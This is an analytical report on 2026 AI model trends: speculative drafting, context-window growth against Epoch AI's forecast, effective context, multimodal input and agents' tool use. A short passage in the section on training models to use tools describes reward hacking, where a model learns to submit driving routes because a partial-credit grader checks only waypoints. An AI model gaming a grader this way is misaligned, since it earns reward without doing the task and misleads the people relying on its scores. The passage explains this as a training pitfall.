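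Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent used multi-token prediction for drafting in earlier 2026 models and list a newer type of drafter in later ones. Tencent's August model had a prediction layer with 10 billion parameters. Its successor, Hy4, has a five-layer, 3.3-billion-parameter drafter that reuses the main model's KV cache and the tokens its indexer has already selected. StepFun, by contrast, kept three prediction layers from February to September.

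Drafting is therefore likely to persist in some form as long as reading memory takes longer than arithmetic. Closed developers have the same reason to use it, although customers cannot tell from the output text whether they do. The speed-up is unlikely to grow steadily, since a longer draft adds little unless the guesses also become more accurate.

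## Longer context windows

In June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a context window of at most 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Less than two years later, Meta advertised a window of ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout. A context window measures only how much text a model accepts. Effective context is the input length up to which a model still reaches a set accuracy on a given test. One estimate of Scout's effective context is less than a page.

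### A forecast of 2.6 billion tokens

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. It collected the window sizes and release dates of 123 models, kept those with one of the ten longest windows at the time of their release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length over time.

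At 30-fold growth a year, the longest window should have grown about 260-fold in the 1.64 years between Scout's release on 5 April 2025 and late November 2026, reaching about 2.6 billion tokens. Even the bottom of the confidence interval implies about 440 million. The closest thing to a new record is the 12-million-token window that the start-up Subquadratic offered in May 2026 with its SubQ model. Its next model, Savant, starts at 4 million tokens, according to *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026). Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, said he wanted customers to get used to that size first.

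Scout may be an unfair starting point, because its window was five times as long as any other in the data. The claimed rate forecasts about 260 million tokens when applied to the one million of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's current models still accept one million. The forecast is more than 200 times too high from either starting point.

The slowdown was already visible in Epoch AI's data. The longest window grew about 60-fold between June 2023 and May 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro reached two million tokens. It grew only fivefold in the next eleven months, entirely because of Llama 4 Scout. Meanwhile, Google went from two million tokens back to one million with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single trend line through the whole period hid the slowdown by spreading the early jump over both years.

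### One million tokens as the usual size

The leading closed models now have context windows of almost the same size. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up compiled from the vendors' pages, gives 1.05 million for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models and one million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and all four Gemini 4 models.

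Open-weight models reached the same context window size during 2026. At least five developers raised their windows to 1,048,576 tokens that year, and no 2026 model in Raschka's gallery is listed with a larger one.

| Developer | Earlier model | Window | Later model | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (February) | 202,752 | GLM-5.2 (June) | 1,048,576 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (March) | 204,800 | M3 (June) | 1,048,576 |
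| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January) | 262,144 | Kimi K3 (July) | 1,048,576 |
| Tencent | Hy3-preview (April) | 262,144 | 770-billion-parameter model (August) | 1,048,576 |
| StepFun | Step 3.5 Flash (February) | 262,144 | 600-billion-parameter model (September) | 1,048,576 |

Small models have since gained long context windows too. Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has a window of one million tokens and costs 10 cents per million input tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). NVIDIA offers the same length in an open-weight model with only 3 billion active parameters.

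The longest context window has nearly stopped growing, while the typical new model's window has kept growing. This can't continue for long, because once most new models accept a million tokens, the typical window can grow only if leading developers go beyond that size.

Output limits have more room to grow. Gemini 1.5 Pro could write 8,192 tokens at a time in early 2024. Gemini 4 models can write roughly 64,000 tokens by default and up to a million with a slower option that runs in the background.

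### How Epoch AI estimated effective context

Epoch AI also used two tests to estimate the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Fiction.liveBench consists of questions about long stories. In MRCR, the model must find one particular passage in a long conversation that also contains similar ones. Epoch AI chose the easiest version of MRCR, which has only one similar passage.

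For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crossed 80 per cent. It then averaged the lengths from the two tests. If a model had a result on only one test, Epoch AI estimated the other from the relationship between the tests, which was fairly weak (R² = 0.37).

By this measure, effective context grew over 250-fold in nine months, much faster than the windows themselves grew. The implied yearly rate was 3,000-fold, but the confidence interval ran from 200-fold to 20,000-fold, and Epoch AI said the rate was hard to estimate precisely.

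| Model | Release | Advertised window | Estimated length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 25 March 2025 | 1 million | 122,500 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 9 April 2025 | 1 million | 13,600 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,900 |
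| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 6 May 2025 | 1 million | 25,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 5 June 2025 | 1 million | 876,900 |

Scout's estimate is about 1/20,000 of its window. OpenAI's o3 did far better with a window 1/50 as long, so a model's advertised window size is a poor guide to how much text it can use.

The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by a factor of 64 between the April and June previews. The experimental version and the April preview have the same date in their identifiers, which suggests they were nearly the same model, yet their estimates differ by a factor of nine.

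Such differences can arise because accuracy often falls slowly with length. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 85 per cent at 10,000. If it keeps losing 10 points for every tenfold increase in length, its score will fall to 80 per cent at about 32,000 tokens. If it had scored 87.5 per cent at 10,000 tokens, the same calculation would give 100,000. A difference of 2.5 points, which could easily be noise, would triple the estimate.

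The highest value is also an extrapolation, since Fiction.liveBench goes up to only 192,000 tokens. Without the June preview, the highest estimate would be about 142,000 tokens instead of 877,000, and the record would have risen about 21-fold since September 2024 instead of 128-fold.

Reasoning and prompting also affect effective context. Four models appear in the data a second time with the label "8k", which probably means a reasoning budget of about 8,000 tokens. The estimates of effective context for these versions are four to eight times as high. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison describes an older example from Anthropic's tests of Claude 2.1. The model had to answer a question using a single sentence deep in a long document, and it succeeded 27 per cent of the time. When Anthropic started the model's reply with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence, the score rose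 to 98 per cent.

### Accuracy falls as the input grows

Longer inputs often come with harder tasks, so a lower score on a long text may have nothing to do with its length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Chroma sells software for searching documents, so it benefits if long inputs look unreliable, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

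Most of Chroma's experiments extend a common test called needle in a haystack, in which a model has to find one sentence, the needle, in a long text about other things. In the usual version, the needle shares words with the question, and most models get nearly perfect scores. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some close to the question's wording and others more ambiguous. It tested 18 models at eight input lengths, with the needle in eleven positions.

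Accuracy fell as the text got longer in every experiment, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The models could usually answer these harder questions when the text was short, so difficulty alone does not explain the failures. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

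All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences in the surrounding text. Chroma has no explanation for this, or for why accuracy falls as the input gets longer.

In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about past chats using either the full chat history, which averaged 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Reasoning improved the results for both versions but did not close the gap. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of search software, because Chroma took the relevant parts from a labelled dataset and adjusted them by hand, whereas a real search system would miss some of them.

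Chroma's tests measure whether models can find and use something in the text. Models can also fail to notice that something is missing, even in fairly short inputs. Willison describes AbsenceBench, which gives a model a document and a copy with parts removed, then asks it to identify the missing parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95 per cent on number sequences but only 31 per cent on code changes. The AbsenceBench paper suggests that attention may be the cause, because a model cannot attend to text that isn't there.

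### Long-context results from 2026

These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do well on at least one demanding test. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2 per cent on GraphWalks with inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. In GraphWalks, the model is given a large network of points labelled with random codes and must trace the connections outward from one of them. The answer depends on many exact links scattered through the input, so a model that could use only the first 100,000 tokens would fail.

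But this is Google's own figure, and the task is artificial. The codes match exactly, which was the easy case in Chroma's experiments. A high score does not show that the model can follow an argument through a thousand pages or pick the right one of several similar passages. On the version of MRCR with seven distracting passages, the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 per cent only at 8,000 tokens, despite its estimated effective context of 877,000. A forecaster would need results from 2026 models on that version to know how much this ability has improved.

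Users' accounts suggest slower progress. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. In June 2025, a user on the forum Hacker News put the limit for Gemini 2.5 at around 100,000. Whedon told Dotson in December 2026 that the companies Subquadratic works with typically use 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even when a model accepts a million. These are anecdotes about different tasks, and Whedon sells a product that is supposed to solve the problem. They still support the claim that usable length is growing, though far more slowly than 3,000-fold a year.

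### Training data and serving costs

Developers could offer longer windows but have reasons not to. Google reported promising research results with ten million tokens when it announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, more than a year before Scout. Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind did not release the ten-million-token version because it cost too much to run.

Longer context windows require more memory. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small model from January 2025, needs at least 120 GB to process a million tokens. Its parameters take up only about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, so most of the memory goes to handling the long input. Newer forms of attention have made the KV cache much smaller, but not small enough for the windows that the 30-fold trend implied. Even at DeepSeek V4-Pro's 9.6 KiB per token, a text of 2.6 billion tokens would need about 26 terabytes of cache, or 16 times the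 memory the model's parameters take up at one byte each.

Suitable training data is probably scarce too. The first Harry Potter novel is about 100,000 tokens long, so a million-token example would be as long as ten such books. It would also need connections between distant parts, or the model could predict the text well without learning to use distant context.

Many developers do most of the training on shorter texts and extend the window later. Baidu pretrained ERNIE 5.5 Flash on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and extended the window to a million in fine-tuning. Several of Alibaba's Qwen models accept 262,144 tokens natively and about a million with YaRN, a method that rescales the position encoding. A model extended in these ways may have had little training on texts long enough to fill its window.

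### Surcharges for long prompts

In 2024, Google charged twice as much per input token for Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts above 128,000 tokens. Anthropic introduced a similar surcharge in August 2025, doubling Claude Sonnet 4's input price above 200,000 tokens and raising its output price by 50%.

Anthropic dropped its long-context surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. At the time, Willison noted that Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as did OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI applied the same threshold to GPT-6 Astra later in the year. The higher rate covers the whole request, so adding one token to a 272,000-token prompt raises its price from $2.72 to $5.44. The maximum input of 922,000 tokens costs $18.44. A prompt of that length would cost about $7.40 with Claude Fable 5.2, though the two models may divide the same text into different numbers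 of tokens.

Anthropic's decision may mean that long prompts have become cheap enough to serve at the standard rate, or that the company accepts a lower margin on them to attract customers. The decision may not apply to all of its models. TecAdmin lists a price for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's low-cost model, only for prompts under 100,000 tokens, which suggests a higher rate for longer prompts.

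### Search, summaries and built-in memory

Customers who can't afford a long prompt, or doubt that the model will use all of it well, can give the model less text. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system picks the passages most likely to answer a question and puts only those in the prompt. This works well when the answer is in one or two places, but less well when it depends on details scattered through a long history, because each detail may look irrelevant on its own. Passages chosen for one question may also leave out information required for the next.

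Another method is to replace old text with a summary. In many current products, the software around the model does this automatically. The Hacker News user who complained about Gemini 2.5 did it manually, regularly asking for a summary and using it to start a new conversation, which also removed earlier mistakes and dead ends. But a summary may leave out details that later turn out to matter, and the model can't recover them.

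Some developers build memory into the model itself. In *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, Riley (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that can draw on up to 120 million stored tokens and controls when it retrieves them. In 0G Labs' own tests, it beat Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on seven of ten benchmarks. But the three larger models relied on a retrieval system that 0G Labs set up, so a weak system may account for part of their lower scores. The memory is not directly comparable with a context window, because the model retrieves parts of it instead of processing all the stored tokens at once.

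### The case for much longer contexts

Epoch AI argues that much longer contexts could still matter a lot, mainly because they might let a model learn as it works. Current models retain little from one conversation to the next. If a model could keep months of work in its context, it could learn from its earlier mistakes without any change to its parameters.

The context length needed for this would depend on what the model stores. Epoch AI assumes that a screen recording takes 250 tokens per image at two images per second. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour, and ten billion cover about eight months of continuous recording. Text takes far less space. Epoch AI estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks comes to about 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 35 million a year. By that estimate, today's usual window holds ten days of experience, and SubQ's 12 million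 tokens would hold four months.

Longer contexts would also help with training. In reinforcement learning, models could make longer attempts at tasks that take days or weeks, and other models could check the results. But experiments of that length would slow research, because developers would have to wait weeks to find out whether a new method worked.

One objection is that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. Epoch AI partly accepts this, but suggests that models could organise their notes during idle time or store experience in a learned KV cache instead of text. Neither idea solves the problem that models often become unreliable well before their context windows are full. In one test Epoch AI mentions, models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lose large sums long before they run out of context.

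The potential benefits do not depend on how fast windows grow, but Epoch AI's timing for them does. It wrote that they could arrive "very soon" if context growth continued at even a fraction of 30-fold a year. Since then, windows of a million tokens have become common, but the longest windows at the leading developers have not grown. For the next generation or two, a forecaster can count on windows of about a million tokens and can expect models to use them better. The standard window could get longer, probably in a sudden jump like the move of many open-weight models from about 200,000 tokens to a million in 2026, but past growth rates cannot be used to predict when.

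## Images, audio and video as input

Images, audio and video take up space in the same context window as text. Most leading models now accept images, but fewer accept audio or video. Several models that accept images reply only in text.

### Three ways to feed a picture to a language model

A language model processes vectors of a fixed width, so a picture has to become a series of such vectors. The software first cuts it into small squares called patches. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. In most designs an encoder, a separate neural network for images, turns the patches into vectors that describe their content. A projector, often a single matrix, then converts those vectors to the width of the language model:

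hᵢ = W · E(x)ᵢ

Here x is the picture, E the encoder, W the projector and hᵢ the i-th resulting vector. The language model processes hᵢ much like a word embedding, so attention can connect a word in the question with part of the picture.

The method that requires the least training is to attach an encoder to a finished text model and leave the text model's parameters unchanged. Outside developers did this with DeepSeek V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, which accepted only text. *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4* uses a trained projector to connect the image encoder from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to a frozen copy of DeepSeek's model. Another community version, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Vision*, uses an adapter that adds the image through extra attention layers. Requests without an image skip the encoder and the adapter, so the model handles text exactly as before.

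The drawback is that a frozen text model cannot adapt to pictures. The version with the adapter scored 54.6 per cent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision model with about a fortieth as many parameters, scored 58.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the test set-ups differed and the adapter's developers call their model an unfinished starting point.

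Joint training removes this restriction by training the language model's own parameters on pictures and text together. Developers call the result "natively multimodal". The term refers to training, and such a model usually still has an encoder, as Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model does. The term is also used loosely. Raschka calls the image, video and audio encoders in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 native, although Xiaomi added them to the design of an earlier model. One can therefore infer little from the label about how early in training a model was first given pictures.

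Google's Gemma 4 12B has no encoder at all. It projects the raw patches directly into the language model:

hᵢ = W · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the list of pixel values in patch i. The language model's layers have to do the work that an encoder would otherwise do. It handles sound in the same way. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* presents the model as a way to run multimodal software on a laptop, where memory is short.

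Direct projection would save little memory in a large model. According to Google's *Gemma 4 31B*, the image encoder in the 31-billion-parameter version has about 550 million parameters, less than 2 per cent of the total. The two smallest versions have image encoders of about 150 million parameters and audio encoders of about 300 million. The technique is also too new to call a trend, since Google still uses encoders in the rest of the Gemma 4 family and the 12B has no successor yet.

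### How many tokens a picture or a minute of video takes up

OpenAI calculates how many tokens an image takes up in GPT-6 Astra by counting the 32 × 32-pixel patches needed to cover it and multiplying by 1.2. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 patches, so it takes up 1,229 tokens and costs about 1.2 cents at Astra's standard input price of $10 per million tokens.

Phone photos are larger. Astra keeps the full resolution by default, so a photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels needs 125 × 94 = 11,750 patches, or 14,100 tokens, about as many as 10,000 words of text. The "high" setting shrinks the photo to at most 2,500 patches, and "low" shrinks it to 512 × 384 pixels, or 231 tokens.

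The same photo takes up very different numbers of tokens in other models. The table shows token counts calculated from the rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in DeepSeek's *Vision*.

| Model and setting | Tokens for a 4,000 × 3,000 photo |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 765 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | At most 1,024 |
| Gemini 3, default | About 1,120 |
| Claude, standard-resolution models | At most 1,568 |
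| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | At most 3,000 |
| Claude, high-resolution models | At most 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 14,100 |

Three developers have raised their limits on tokens per image. OpenAI's default count for this photo is 18 times what it was with GPT-4o. Claude's limit was about 1,600 tokens in 2025, according to Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and is now about three times as high in the high-resolution models. DeepSeek allowed 384 tokens per image in an experimental model in August 2026 and raised this to 1,024 in September. More tokens preserve more detail, which matters for reading small print or operating a computer from screenshots. But the limit, like the size of a context window, is a specification and doesn't measure how well a model uses those tokens.

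Google's Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default. In Gemini 3 models each frame takes 70 tokens, so a minute of video takes 60 × 70 = 4,200 tokens, plus a fixed number per second for sound. A million tokens would hold almost four hours of silent video, or about one hour at the 280-token setting required to read small text in the frames. Epoch AI estimated that a million tokens hold half an hour of screen recording, assuming 500 tokens per second, about seven times Gemini 3's default.

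Sampling one frame per second can miss a quick movement. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, describes an alternative in which the model moves through the video's timeline and loads only the frames, sound and transcript it needs. This saves tokens on long recordings, but the model can miss events in the parts it doesn't load.

### From closed models to open-weight ones

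The three leading closed developers all added image input within about a year. The main open-weight models followed much later.

| Developer | First main model that accepts pictures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Announced March 2023, in ChatGPT from September 2023 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | March 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 |
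| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | November 2026 |

Developers that adopted image input early have kept it. Anthropic's *Vision* lists 19 Claude models that accept images, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2, including the low-cost Haiku models. Moonshot kept image input in Kimi K3 even though it replaced most of the attention layers it had used in K2.5.

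Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, first offered image input in a separate model. In April 2026 it released GLM-5V-Turbo for visual programming, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu expands AI agent push with new vision-capable coding model* (2026). Z.ai's *Model Overview* lists GLM-5.3-Flash, which followed in August, as the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series. The flagship gained vision only with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

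DeepSeek added image input even faster. Parameter reported that the V4 models accepted only text when they launched in April 2026, and that the company said it was working on multimodal versions. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began testing an image mode in its chatbot the same month. Software developers got an experimental model in August. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September, has image input built in.

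V4.1-Flash is the 552-billion-parameter model with separate encoder and decoder layers for text, and DeepSeek describes it as the smallest in a new family. Since 14 September, DeepSeek has also sent requests for the text-only V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, and it will continue to do so until V4.1-Pro launches. Anyone who wants to use V4-Pro now has to run the published weights or find another provider.

The clearest remaining exception among large models is Reflection's Beam, which Raschka describes as text-only. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash base model, from November 2026, is also text-only, but developers can add image input to a base model in later training. Since July, Raschka's gallery has gained at least nine models with more than 500 billion parameters that accept images. The cards for recent large models from Tencent, InclusionAI and StepFun don't indicate whether the models accept images.

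### Video, sound and other kinds of output

Support for video and audio is less consistent. Google's Gemini models and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 accept both. Google's *Media resolution* gives rules for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. GLM-5.3-Flash accepts video and images, but Z.ai does not list audio as an input. DeepSeek's documentation covers only still images.

The guides for GPT-6 Astra and Claude also describe only still pictures, but a customer can send a video as a series of frames, without the sound. At Astra's "low" setting, a square frame takes up 308 tokens, so one frame per second comes to about 18,500 tokens a minute, more than four times Gemini's default. Astra accepts at most 1,500 pictures per request, or 25 minutes of video at that rate.

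A developer may support audio input in a small model but not in a larger one. Gemma 4's two smallest versions and its 12-billion-parameter version accept audio, but the 31-billion-parameter version does not. Google designed the two smallest for phones and similar devices, where people are more likely to speak to a model. Audio input in a developer's small model is therefore weak evidence that its next flagship will support it.

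Models that accept pictures or speech cannot necessarily produce them. GLM-5.3-Flash outputs only text, as does Kimi K2.6 on DigitalOcean, according to DigitalOcean's *How to Use Multimodal Inference*. When a customer asks GPT-6 Astra for a picture, it calls a tool that passes the work to one of OpenAI's separate GPT Image models.

This arrangement lets OpenAI improve its image generator without replacing the main model. It also makes a model's outputs hard to forecast from a product's feature list, since a feature can move between models without customers noticing. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024 as a single model that could both listen and speak, but later flagships may not do the same. Which model produces a picture or a spoken answer may not matter to customers who only want the result.

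### How much of a visual score comes from the picture

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without being given the picture. The question's wording may give away the answer, or the training data may have covered the subject. Researchers can measure this by running the same test without the pictures. The difference between the two scores is a better measure of what the model gains from vision than the original score.

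This control matters when comparing generations. Suppose one model scores 60 per cent with the pictures and 40 per cent without them, and its successor scores 70 and 55. The score with the pictures has risen by 10 points, but the pictures now add only 15 points instead of 20, so the improvement came from what the successor can do with the text alone.

DeepSeek published something close to this control for its experimental image model, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp. On two tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), DeepSeek also ran the July version of V4-Flash and let it ignore the images.

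| Test | With pictures | Text-only model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApexBench | 36.5 | 26.2 | 10.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27.3 | 25.2 | 2.1 |

The text-only model scored 72 per cent as high as the image model on ApexBench and 92 per cent as high on Agents' Last Exam. The difference may not come entirely from vision, because the image model had further training that could have changed how it handles text. A stricter test would give the same model the same tasks with and without pictures.

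The comparison covers only one generation, so it cannot show whether visual ability is improving. DeepSeek also reports 64.3 on Chartography and 35.0 on ZeroBench, where a model gets five attempts per question, but gives no score for either test with the images removed. In October it said that an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, did better on vision benchmarks, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Without image-free scores on those benchmarks, a forecaster cannot tell how much of the gain comes from better visual ability.

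OpenAI's guide warns that its vision models may only estimate the number of objects in a picture and may struggle to locate things precisely, such as pieces on a chessboard. They may also misread rotated text and graphs that distinguish lines by colour or by dashes. The guide gives no error rates, so it does not show how often GPT-6 Astra makes these mistakes or whether earlier models made more. Demonstrations can give a more favourable impression. For example, CnTechPost reported that DeepSeek's chatbot identified Qing dynasty artefacts and rebuilt a web page's code from a screenshot.

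### What to expect from the next models

Image input is among the features most likely to persist. It has lasted through several model generations at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and developers have strong reasons to keep it. Customers work with scanned documents, charts and screenshots, and an image encoder adds very little to the size of a large model. The forecast is slightly less certain for DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have each had only one main release with image input, but neither has an obvious reason to remove it.

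The number of developers offering image input cannot keep growing for long, because few large text-only models remain. The token limit per image could still rise, but it has not changed steadily enough to project. OpenAI counts the 4,000 × 3,000 photo as 765 tokens with GPT-4o, 630 with GPT-5.1 and about 3,700 with GPT-5.2. Budgets for image-heavy work should therefore allow for a new default that changes the bill even if the price per token stays the same.

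Forecasts for audio, video and image generation have to be made separately for each developer. To be useful for a specific visual task, a model must do more than accept the file. A hospital can expect next year's models to accept a CT scan, but OpenAI says in its current guide that its models are not suitable for interpreting one.

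## Tool use and the software around the model

A language model produces only tokens. To search a database, edit a file or click a button, it needs other software, called the harness, to turn some of those tokens into actions. The harness also supplies the model's tools and manages the context, so a better harness can raise a model's scores without any change to the model.

### One tool call, step by step

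Suppose an employee asks which October invoices are still unpaid. The harness has a tool that searches the company's accounts, and it puts a description of this tool into the context along with the question. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, in this case a month and a payment status. The model processes the description like any other text, then generates a structured request such as

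find_invoices(month = "2026-10", status = "unpaid")

and ends its turn. Nothing has happened in the accounts yet. The harness checks that the inputs are valid and that the user allows the action, runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If the search fails, the error message goes into the context instead, and the model can correct its request. Otherwise it can answer the question or ask for another tool, perhaps one that opens the oldest invoice. An agent repeats this loop until the task is finished.

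The loop uses a lot of input. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from a platform that gives customers access to hundreds of models, an agent sends its whole context again at every step. If the context starts with c tokens and each step adds d, then n calls to the model take

total input = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

If an agent's first call contains 10,000 tokens and each later call adds 500, then 100 calls contain about 3.5 million tokens in total, although the last contains only 59,500. About 98 per cent of the total is repetition, which the provider can read from a stored KV cache. Real agents come fairly close to that share. In September 2026, cached input made up just under 90 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, and output only about 1 per cent.

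### From function calls to long-running agents

OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface in June 2023. This let developers describe their functions in a fixed format and receive the model's requests to call them in a matching format. Before that, developers had to extract requests from ordinary prose, which failed whenever a model phrased something unexpectedly.

In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, which gives the model screenshots and lets it request clicks and keystrokes, so it can operate programs designed only for people. In November, it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to harnesses. Connecting 10 harnesses to 20 services could take 200 separate connectors without a standard, but takes only 30 implementations with one, because each harness and service needs to support the protocol only once. *How are AI agents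 used?* (2026) covers 177,000 publicly available MCP tools. Having so many tools gives developers a reason to keep supporting the protocol, though the count does not measure how often anyone uses them.

Agents then began to work on longer tasks. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) singles out Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's coding agent released on 29 September 2025, as a major expansion of what agents could do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent, estimates how long users' requests would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These figures count requests, some of which the agent may have failed to complete.

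### Training a model to use tools

Training usually starts with supervised examples, each recording a complete task with its tool descriptions, requests, results and final answer. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but developers normally count only its errors on requests and answers, because the tools produce the results. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) generates its data from reference runs, known as gold trajectories, and tests agents on different tasks.

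A model learns little about recovering from its own mistakes by training on examples of runs without errors. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts in a simulated environment. OSWorld, a 2024 computer-use test, has the parts such an environment needs: a virtual machine snapshot that restores the same files and windows before every attempt, an instruction that states the goal, and a script that checks the final state and returns a score.

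Long tasks make reinforcement learning difficult. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, there is a 72 per cent chance (0.98¹⁶) that 16 attempts will all fail. When they all fail, a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Partial credit solves that problem but gives the model more opportunities to earn points without doing the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grading script checks only the waypoints, a driving route can earn full credit, and a model trained on that score could learn to submit driving routes.

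### Which models can use tools, and how much customers use them

Tool calling is now a standard feature. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer computer-use tools in their APIs. XLANG Lab tested models from five developers on the same desktop tasks. The Claude models used Anthropic's tool, while those from OpenAI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot wrote short scripts to control the mouse and keyboard. Tool calling has therefore spread well beyond the companies that introduced it, but request formats still differ.

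*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, distinguishes requests that offer the model a tool from responses in which the model calls one. In early 2025, a few models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for most of the tokens in requests with tools. Models from other developers, including xAI and Z.ai, gained share later that year.

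Borri and colleagues continue the record to September 2026. Their measure is the share of tokens in responses that end with a tool call.

| Month | Total tokens | Share in responses ending with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 trillion | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 trillion | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 trillion | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 trillion | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 trillion | 50.6% |
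| June 2026 | 188.3 trillion | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 trillion | 76.8% |

The share fell by almost half between May and June 2025 and then stayed flat until September, so a forecaster that summer would have had little reason to expect the rise that followed. The share has risen every month since, by 42 points in the six months to March 2026 and by 26 points in the next six. Its growth has to slow further as it approaches 100 per cent, even if the number of tool calls keeps growing quickly.

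Token share overstates how common tool use is, because agents resend so much text. In a sample of OpenRouter traffic from June to October 2026, agent tasks averaged about 48,000 tokens per request, coding tasks 61,000 and everything else 9,500. Agent and coding tasks together used two-thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of the requests, based on dividing each group's tokens by its average request size.

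Requests have also become longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 by late 2025, while the average output grew from 150 to 400. Most of the growth in prompts came from programming. The 2026 sample implies an average of about 21,000 tokens per request, including output.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. The platform handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, and its users choose among hundreds of models instead of using one company's app. In 2025, role-playing made up about half of its traffic to open-weight models. Total volume grew more than 20-fold in the year to September 2026, so much of the shift may come from new customers who were already using agents when they joined, rather than from existing customers who changed their habits.

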